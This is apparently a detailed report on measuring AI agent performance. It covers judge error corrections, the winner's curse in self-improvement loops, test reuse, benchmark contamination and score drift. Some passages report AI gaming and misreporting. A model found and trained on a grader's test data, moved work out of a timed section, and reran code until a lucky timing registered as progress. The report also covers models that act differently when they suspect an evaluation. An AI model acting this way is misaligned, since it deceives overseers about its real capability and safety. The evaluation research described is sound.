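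Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been correct about 92.5 percent of the time.

For this reason, many studies also report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes everything. Jain and colleagues also tried rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. This caught 31 percent of the invalid feedback, compared with 19 percent for a majority vote, and still passed 95.5 percent of the valid feedback.

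Judges can do much better when the criteria are concrete. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7 percent of the rubric criteria across 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89. The best judge in Wang and colleagues' study matched the final human verdict on 90.9 percent of runs. Pairs of human annotators had agreed on 88.4 percent before discussing their differences, so the judge did about as well as a person could be expected to.

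Some judges are too strict. On the runs that nearly every judging method got wrong, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, while a Qwen model mostly accepted failures. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, a judge that saw the whole run was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. A judge that worked step by step gave the same agents an average score of 0.83, while people gave them 0.70.

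### Passing the tests and being fit to use

Automatic tests aren't biased toward long answers or familiar prose, but they check only what somebody wrote a test for. In August 2025 METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have merged as they were. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

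The sample was tiny, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of the projects concerned reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR also included 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for that strictness, the maintainers' approval rate for the AI changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

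METR didn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the frontier. The evidence that the gap was growing was weak, and it disappeared when METR counted only models that were leading in their time.

Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests may do this because they were written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's follow-up, where maintainers reviewed changes that the tests had rejected for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue.

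### Correcting the score for judge error

Two numbers describe how a yes-or-no judge errs. *Sensitivity* is the share of good work it passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad work it rejects. The observed pass rate combines good work that passed with bad work that slipped through:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

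true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 84 percent of Packhorse's jobs, and people who check its verdicts find that it passes 95 percent of good work and rejects 60 percent of bad work. The corrected pass rate is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, or 80 percent.

The correction is only 4 points here, but it gets much larger for a weaker agent.

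| True success rate | Pass rate reported by this judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 89% | 89% |
| 100% | 95% |

With this judge, an agent that always fails would score 40 percent on average, and one that always succeeds would score 95 percent. Every real gain therefore shrinks to 55 percent of its size, so a 10-point improvement appears as 5.5 points.

METR's adjustment for strict maintainers is the same formula with a specificity of 1. If maintainers approve 68 percent of good changes and never approve a bad one, an observed approval rate of 34 percent means that 0.34 / 0.68, or 50 percent, of the changes are good.

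If the judge passes everything, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the correction's denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that the coffee brand's release check had this problem because it flagged nothing, so its results gave no information about the number of defects.

### How many cases people must grade

A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of jobs that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

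variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here θ is the corrected rate, p the observed rate over n jobs, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad jobs in the calibration set.

Suppose the team grades 200 random jobs and finds 160 good and 40 bad. Even if the judge then marks an unlimited number of other jobs, the corrected score of 80 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 440 human-graded jobs. If the team grades 200 jobs and the judge marks only 200 others, the margin is 12 points, compared with 5 for the uncorrected score. The uncorrected score looks more precise only because its margin leaves out the judge's errors.

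Human grades alone would do better in this case. Grading 200 randomly chosen jobs by hand estimates an 80 percent success rate to within 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on one set of human preferences and found none accurate enough to beat human grading with the same number of human labels, though a judge on an easier benchmark was. Packhorse's judge would be worth using if its sensitivity and specificity were 95 percent, because the margin with 200 human grades and unlimited judged jobs would then fall to about 3.4 points.

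There is also a way to get some benefit from a mediocre judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests a method called PPI++, which starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all jobs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

If the random sample happened to contain unusually easy jobs, the judge's pass rate would probably be higher on that sample too, and the second term would lower the estimate. With the best λ, about 0.65 here, the margin from 200 human grades shrinks from 5.5 to about 4.4 points. However, every version of the agent needs its own human grades.

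The older correction takes less work because a team can reuse the judge's error rates, but only while those rates stay the same. Fiedler shows that they can change with the model being graded. On a set of biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 when it graded answers by Gemma 3 12B, and to 1.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A sum of 1 means that the judge can't tell good work from bad. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and might have been due to chance.

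*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption. It calibrated a judge on 164 pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the calibration pairs compared two human reviewers, so applying the correction to such pairs meant assuming that the judge's error rates were the same for them. The paper describes this as plausible but untested.

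Packhorse could have the same problem after an update that makes its bad work more convincing. Suppose it still succeeds on 80 percent of jobs, but the judge now rejects only 40 percent of its failures, down from 60 percent. The observed success rate rises from 84 to 88 percent, a false gain of 4 points. Correcting for the judge's old error rates makes the false gain larger, because the corrected rate rises 7 points, from 80 to 87 percent.

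The team should therefore calibrate again whenever it changes the agent's underlying model, the kinds of tasks, the rubric or the judge. It should also grade some recent jobs by hand between those changes, since the work users ask for may shift even when the team changes nothing. A check on 30 failed jobs measures specificity only to within about 18 percentage points, which is enough to notice that a judge has stopped rejecting bad work but could easily miss a fall from 60 to 50 percent.

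## How choosing changes by the score inflates it

Most builders also use their score to decide which changes to keep, as Bob's loop did automatically. A score used this way tends to rise even when none of the changes helps.

Suppose Packhorse has 100 tasks and an 80 percent chance of passing each one. One run then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. A useless change, such as swapping two sentences in the instructions, leaves the chance at 80 percent, but its run will still beat the old version's about 46 percent of the time. If the team tries 20 useless variants and picks the best, the winner's expected score is

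80 + 4κ₂₀ ≈ 80 + 4 × 1.87 ≈ 87.5

where κ₂₀ is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard bell curve. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the same quantity, which is already 1.03 for four candidates, so the first few variants do much of the damage. If the team reran the winner, its expected score would be 80 again. Some real tasks always pass or always fail, and these add no luck from run to run, so 7.5 points is the most one would expect from noise alone here.

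Trying the variants one at a time has nearly the same effect. If the changes are useless and the team keeps any that beats the best score so far, the k-th score has a 1 in k chance of being the highest yet (ignoring ties). Over 20 changes, that adds up to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21, or about 2.6 accepted changes. The log then shows two or three improvements and a record near 87, which looks like steady progress.

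Harmful changes get through too. If a measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, a change that lowers the true score by 4 points will look like a gain 16 percent of the time, by an average of about 2 points. The lucky record also blocks good changes. A change that raises Packhorse's true score to 83 percent has only about a one in nine chance of beating 87.5 in a single run. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, though they couldn't isolate it in their data.

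### Luck, fitted tasks and fooled graders

A gain that survives a rerun can still be worthless. The team might tell Packhorse that "dates in this project put the day first", which fixes three of the 100 tasks and does nothing for the next customer. Or Packhorse might find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work. Harder checks remove these false gains one at a time:

| Source of the gain | Same tasks again | New tasks, same grader | New tasks, graded by people |
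|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky noise | disappears | disappears | disappears |
| Fitting to the tasks | remains | disappears | disappears |
| Exploiting the grader | remains | usually remains | disappears |
| Real improvement | remains | remains | remains |

All three false gains are cases of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds. In the *regressional* kind, which includes selecting on noise, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. In the *extremal* kind, optimization pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held.

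The *causal* kind arises when the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length just produces longer answers. The line about dates is closest to this kind, because it raises the score without improving general ability. Hundreds of such lines might make Packhorse worse at ordinary work, which would be the extremal kind.

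In the *adversarial* kind, somebody games the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models weren't powerful enough. By April 2026, Anthropic had two new examples from Claude Mythos Preview. One was the training task in which the model moved work out of the timed section, and the other was a forecasting task in which it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic had people review every run that achieved a maximum score. Other builders should do the same, because selecting for high scores also selects for cheats that raise them.

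Mythos Preview also selected on noise by rerunning identical code until a lucky timing became its new best. In its notes, it called the work "pure grind" and a "lucky measurement", and it gave some of the runs names like "finalgrind". An agent can apparently report a result as progress even when it knows the result is noise.

### Reusing a test

Repeatedly using one test is enough to fit to its tasks, even without cheating. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed this with an attack that uses no knowledge of the subject. On a true-or-false test with 100 questions, someone could hand in 100 sheets of random answers, keep those that score at least 50, and answer each question the way most of the kept sheets did. The kept sheets do slightly better than chance on these questions, so the majority answers get about 70 right, but they would get only about 50 right on 100 new questions. The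 false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Most attempts therefore reveal very little about the test. With k attempts and n test examples, the worst-case error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), which hardly grows as attempts are added. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

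In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which adds random noise to its answers so that they reveal less about the particular hidden data. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), such methods support quadratically more queries in the worst case than the standard holdout method.

In practice, reuse did much less harm than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had studied intensively for almost a decade. Models scored lower on the new images, but later models dropped less, because each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than reuse. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting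 in 1,785 submissions to a photo competition. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best are, in effect, running the Ladder.

However, image researchers had the advantage of a much larger test set than most agent builders have. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so a score of 80 percent has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 16 tasks, the same score would have a standard error of 10 points.

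AI agents can avoid overfitting, as the image researchers did, if the test is large. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, most with at least 5,000 validation items. Agents that were told only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. But agents overfitted reliably when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out one.

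### Agents that improve themselves against a fixed test

Hu and Tang studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, with each loop reusing one small test. In a preregistered experiment, the final test score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scores were even more misleading when the loops started from an already competent instruction. With 16 items, these loops' scores rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0 points.

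*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) examined what such loops accept when no real improvement is available. Loops that kept every change that scored better on 40 problems accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of those changes did not help on a separate set. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang did not find a comparable loss in their registered runs, so false acceptances may often be harmless to the agent even though they make its log worthless.

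Larger models have the same trouble carrying gains over to new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite their own scaffolds using 45 command-line tasks. The researchers chose the best version on 10 more tasks and tested it on another 34, where the average score was 63.2 percent both before and after the rewriting. They suspect that a better scaffold can add little on these tasks. On a set of unfamiliar video games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 adapt its scaffold to each game raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5, but this doesn't test whether a scaffold developed on one game helps with the next.

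A long list of accepted changes is also weak evidence of improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites of itself, raising its grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. By the 1-in-k rule, 99 useless rewrites would produce about four new records on average, so chance alone could explain these counts. The researchers tested the gains on separate benchmarks rather than treating the rising grade as proof of general improvement.

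### Publishing only the best result

Selection can also happen after the work is finished, when a developer decides which score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

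Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95 percent interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best scorer is genuine. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but this test doesn't depend on their view of the leaderboard's rules.

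Even if every developer submits a single model, the model at the top is probably there partly by luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they concluded that the leaders' score of 79.2 percent was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping the tasks secret would not help, because the luck comes from their limited number.

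### Rules for accepting a change

Strict acceptance rules make the record of accepted changes more trustworthy, but they may not produce a better agent. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared eight rules in loops of 200 rounds that reused one evaluation set. Under the worst rule, 20.7 percent of accepted changes brought no improvement on held-out data. Under their own rule, which limits the total risk of error in advance and lets the agent learn only whether a change was accepted, there were no false acceptances. Taking the best of up to eight candidates each round led to 75 false acceptances over 30 runs, but the same final gain of about 7 points. Hu and Tang likewise found that, over whole runs, the stricter rules they tried did not beat keeping any change that improved the score.

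Sun and colleagues' guarantee is also too demanding for a small test. It divides the allowed risk among all the decision histories that could have led to the current comparison. With an overall limit of 5 percent and eight candidates a round, the allowance in the tenth round, after two acceptances, is about two in a billion per candidate. Suppose Packhorse passes 80 of 100 tasks and a change fixes all 20 failures without breaking anything. The chance of 20 coin tosses all landing heads is about one in a million, which exceeds the allowance, so even this perfect change would be rejected.

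A small team can get much of the benefit with simpler habits. Before it starts, it should write down how many variants it will try and the smallest gain it will accept. If it tries 20 variants and all are useless, a minimum gain of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference keeps the chance that the best one passes to no more than about 5 percent. With one run of each version on 100 tasks, that minimum is 16 points, and Packhorse has only 20 left to gain. With nine runs of each, it is about 5 points.

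Repeated runs can't reveal fitting, so the team should then compare the winner with the old version on tasks that weren't used to choose it. This second test has only one candidate, so the minimum falls to about 1.6 standard errors. The team should write new tasks for it rather than split a small set in half. When Hu and Tang split 16 items, the result was no better than keep-if-better.

The team also needs a held-out set that it opens rarely, perhaps once a quarter, to measure total progress. In Hu and Tang's 16-item loops, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. An error of 5.7 points can still hide most real gains, so a few hundred items would be better. The team should avoid reading the individual failures, because once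 it starts fixing them, the set becomes another development test and the team will have to write a new held-out set.

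## How the meaning of the number changes between versions

Scores on a held-out set are comparable between builds only if the tasks and the rest of the test setup stay the same. Suppose the Packhorse team replaces its test with a harder one between builds 10 and 11 but keeps plotting the results on the same line. A drop from 88 to 76 would then look like a serious regression even if the agent had not got worse.

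*Drift* is a change in what a score measures while its name stays the same. In an agent project, it can have at least five causes.

| What changes | Example | How to compare old and new builds |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | The team swaps solved bugs for harder ones | Run the old build on the new tasks |
| The judge | A newer model marks the safety answers | Have it mark the old build's saved answers too |
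| Tools and budget | The time limit goes from one hour to four | Rerun the old build with the new limit |
| The raters' standards | Work that earned a 7 in spring earns a 5 in fall | Have raters score saved work from both builds, unlabeled |
| The agent's relation to the test | The model saw the answers in training, or can tell that it is in a test | Write new tasks that resemble real use |

Rerunning an old build on the same test under the same conditions doesn't make its score comparable to the new build's if the new build has memorized the answers, because the old build still has to work them out.

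### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way in different groups of people, or in the same people at different times. Psychologists usually test this with a simple model of each item:

item score = a + b × quality + random error

Here b, the *loading*, sets how strongly the item responds to the quality, and a, the *intercept*, sets its starting level. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of a European survey, describes three levels of invariance. The lowest is *configural*, where the same items measure the same construct. Packhorse would fail this level if "safety" meant only refusing destructive commands in spring but also covered protecting personal data in fall. Without this level, scores cannot be compared at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the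 alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire.

At the *metric* level the loadings are also equal, so one unit of improvement changes the item's score by the same amount in both versions. Equal scores indicate equal quality only at the *scalar* level, where the intercepts are equal too. For example, if a staff rating equals 2 + 0.5 × quality in spring but 1 + 0.5 × quality in fall because the staff have become stricter, an agent whose quality rises from 8 to 10 gets a 6 both times. These ratings are metrically invariant, so the team can compare the gaps between builds rated in spring with the gaps between builds rated in fall, but not a spring rating with a fall one.

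For a pass-or-fail task, difficulty corresponds to the intercept. A task shows *differential item functioning* if two systems of equal ability have different chances of passing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a likely case from Django, a web framework. The task's hidden tests require an "edit_only" parameter, which the task description doesn't ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The task is therefore easier for a family of models that learned Django's release notes, and an equally good programmer without that knowledge would probably fail.

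Even a faithful translation can change an item's difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48.3 percent of the items it tested in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, were significantly harder or easier in other languages than in English. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the figure was 31.8 percent. Across both, the average shift in difficulty would change a system's 50 percent chance of answering an item correctly by about 22 percentage points.

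In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored five families of open models using only the items on which families of similar ability did about equally well. The overall rankings hardly moved. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places, compared with 11 to 25 percent for random selections of the same number of items. On the fifth benchmark there was no such difference, and no family gained consistently.

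Zheng and Yang can't tell whether these items are unfair or reflect real, narrow differences in ability. Either way, if the Packhorse team switches to a model from another family and gains half a point, that gain may depend on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

### New graders, tools and time limits

While preparing its April 2026 system card, Anthropic found that, besides the context-length bug, an older model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes failed to return a properly formatted grade, particularly when the model under test had left a long record of tool use. This lowered scores on two tests of reading charts and scientific figures. Such a fault gets worse as agents use more tools, so it could give a better agent a lower score.

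Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, gave the models more tools for analyzing images, and re-evaluated all the earlier models with the new judge and tools. On LAB-Bench FigQA, which uses figures from biology papers, Opus 4.6 scored 58.5 percent without tools and 75.1 percent with them, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 79.7 and 89.0. The newer model's lead was 21 points without tools and 14 with them. Comparing the older model without tools to the newer one with them would have given a lead of 30.5 points.

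In another change, Anthropic left the tested model's reasoning in the record shown to the judge. This had almost no effect, except that Opus 4.6 scored noticeably lower on the chart test. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore have been wrong for nearly all of them.

Time limits can affect models just as unevenly. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks with fixed time limits, so a model running on a slow server has time for fewer steps and may score lower. Anthropic also ran the tasks with the maintainers' latest fixes and a four-hour limit, and Mythos Preview's score rose from 82 to 92.1 percent and GPT-5.4's from 68.3 to 75.3 percent.

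Outsiders seldom see such changes on a chart, though Epoch AI does note on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and uses 484 of the 500 tasks. Scores can differ even when one group closely follows another's method. Anthropic followed the grading procedure of MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics contests, but got 42.3 percent for Opus 4.6 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where MathArena had measured 47.0 percent.

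### Tasks the model has already seen

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks. Some tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and others checked for features that weren't in the task description.

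The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task, and all of them reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash described details of one fix when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If none of these could be solved by skill, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. Two months later Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed tasks. OpenAI had called such tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may only have been hard. The model may also have guessed the missing details or remembered them.

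Anthropic checked for memorization by having a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix. When Anthropic removed the suspicious problems from SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, between 8 and 15 percent of each set, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. That is good evidence that memory doesn't explain most of the lead. It is weaker evidence about the 93.9 score itself, because the check might miss a model that remembered only a parameter's name and wrote the rest.

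A more direct check is to change the tasks slightly. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer text of CharXiv, the chart test, in its training data, so it altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. All three models it tested scored higher on the altered items, so memorized answers can't have helped much. Anthropic could not easily write equivalent questions for MMMU-Pro, a test with images from textbooks and exams, and left the result out of the card. The Packhorse team could rename variables and change the expected values in 30 of its bugs, then see whether the score drops.

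### Models that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently when it notices that a situation is artificial. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and that reasoning about whether a situation is artificial increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

Two versions of the same model can differ a lot in how often they mention in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares the open models OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 was roughly twice as likely to mention this.

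Suppose Packhorse handles 90 percent of risky requests acceptably when it thinks they are real and 98 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20 percent of the time, it scores 91.6 percent. If the next build suspects a test 40 percent of the time, the score rises to 93.2 percent, although users would see no improvement.

A test that is obviously pretend can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. When the researchers framed requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant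 effects if each comparison used the usual 5 percent level, so the effect looks real but inconsistent. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise notes that models may comply more readily when real consequences seem absent.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior as mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness raised refusal rates for one model, Kimi K2.5, on one safety benchmark, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little causal effect in open-weight reasoning models. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also miss part of the problem. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents describing how evaluations work, and the models scored as safer without mentioning tests. Because even the direction of the effect is uncertain, a builder can't apply a standard correction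 to the score. It is better to build safety tasks from real logs and compare the results with the agent's behavior in use.

### Raters who change their standards

In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the program had helped. Howard suspected that their idea of what counted as dogmatic had changed, and called this *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea's later history in health research. In an influential 1999 definition, Sprangers and Schwartz described it there as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and distinguished three forms.

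In *recalibration*, the person's internal scale changes. Someone who rates back pain 5 out of 10 may call the same pain a 3 after a kidney stone. In *reprioritization*, the person weighs the parts of the quality differently, as when relationships come to matter more than physical fitness after a disabling accident. In *reconceptualization*, the person redefines the quality, for example by starting to count exhaustion as part of mental health after an episode of depression.

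All of this can happen to people who rate an agent. A colleague who spends a weekend using a competitor's better agent may then give Packhorse a 5 for work that used to earn a 7. After Packhorse deletes a customer's file, raters may value caution over speed. The meaning of "useful work" may also expand from fixing bugs to include deciding which bugs to fix.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected a response shift. But the shift appeared in only 16.3 percent of the 4,868 individual effects that the studies investigated. Median sizes for recalibration were mostly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If Packhorse's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 0.3 to 0.45 rating points, or 0.6 to 0.9 points on the headline score. This small drift would change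 the score as much as two or three solved tasks.

Health researchers often look for recalibration with a *then-test*, in which people rate their starting condition again at the end. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain as 8 before treatment and 5 after it. He later thought the 8 should have been a 6, so by his new standard the improvement was 1 point, not 3. This method is weakened by its reliance on memory, and Vanier and colleagues point out that people who expect to have improved tend to remember their past as worse than it was.

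Agent builders have an advantage over doctors because they can save the work being rated. The Packhorse team could mix 20 outputs from last spring with 20 from this week, remove the dates, and have the same people rate them all. The difference between the spring outputs' old and new ratings would estimate the drift without relying on anyone's memory.

### Criteria drift

People's standards can change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners experienced in building products on language models to develop automatic checks for a simple task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes with a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and chose the checks that best matched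 those grades.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. Some wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any answer containing something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant admitted to giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

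Loosening a criterion can raise a score substantially. If each of three entries has an independent 80 percent chance of being a proper noun, all three will be proper nouns in 51 percent of answers, and at least two will be in 90 percent. A team that switched from requiring three proper nouns to requiring two halfway through would record a gain of nearly 40 points from identical output.

Nine volunteers working on one task can't show how common criteria drift is, but the mechanism is believable. Unlike in response shift, where patients' standards usually change because of events in their lives, the graders' standards changed because of the outputs they were grading. Graders may therefore come to accept an agent's persistent fault. Revising the criteria openly and regrading the old outputs is better than freezing the criteria on the first day. Freezing would prevent this problem, but it would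 also lock in criteria that people wrote before they knew what the failures looked like.

The same applies to a model judge's rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that editing a rubric can systematically change the judge's preferences in other areas while preserving its agreement with a benchmark. The team should therefore compare the old and new rubrics on recent work of every kind, as well as on the calibration set.

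### Joining two versions

The Packhorse team kept a copy of build 10 and can run it on the new test, where it scores 71. Build 11's 76 is therefore a gain of 5 points, while the raw series shows a fall of 12. This comparison doesn't depend on the old test at all. (With 200 tasks, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the gain may still be luck.)

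To compare build 11 with builds that took only the old test, the team has to *link* the two tests. The simplest link adds 17 points, the gap between build 10's two scores, to each new score, but this turns any new score above 83% into more than 100%. Working with log-odds, as item response theory does, avoids this problem. Build 10's log-odds are 1.99 on the old test and 0.90 on the new one, so the team adds 1.10 (the difference before rounding) to the log-odds of each new score and converts the result back to a percentage.

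| Build | Old test | New test | Old-test estimate, adding 17 points | Old-test estimate, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 71 | 88 | 88 |
| 11 | not run | 76 | 93 | 90.5 |
| 12 | not run | 84 | 101 | 94 |

The log-odds link can be tested on real benchmarks using Anthropic's figures. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 53.4 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro, while Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent on Pro. Adding Mythos Preview's 24.4-point lead on Pro to Opus 4.6's Verified score predicts that Mythos Preview would score 105 percent on Verified. Adding the lead in log-odds instead predicts 92.8 percent, close to the actual 93.9.

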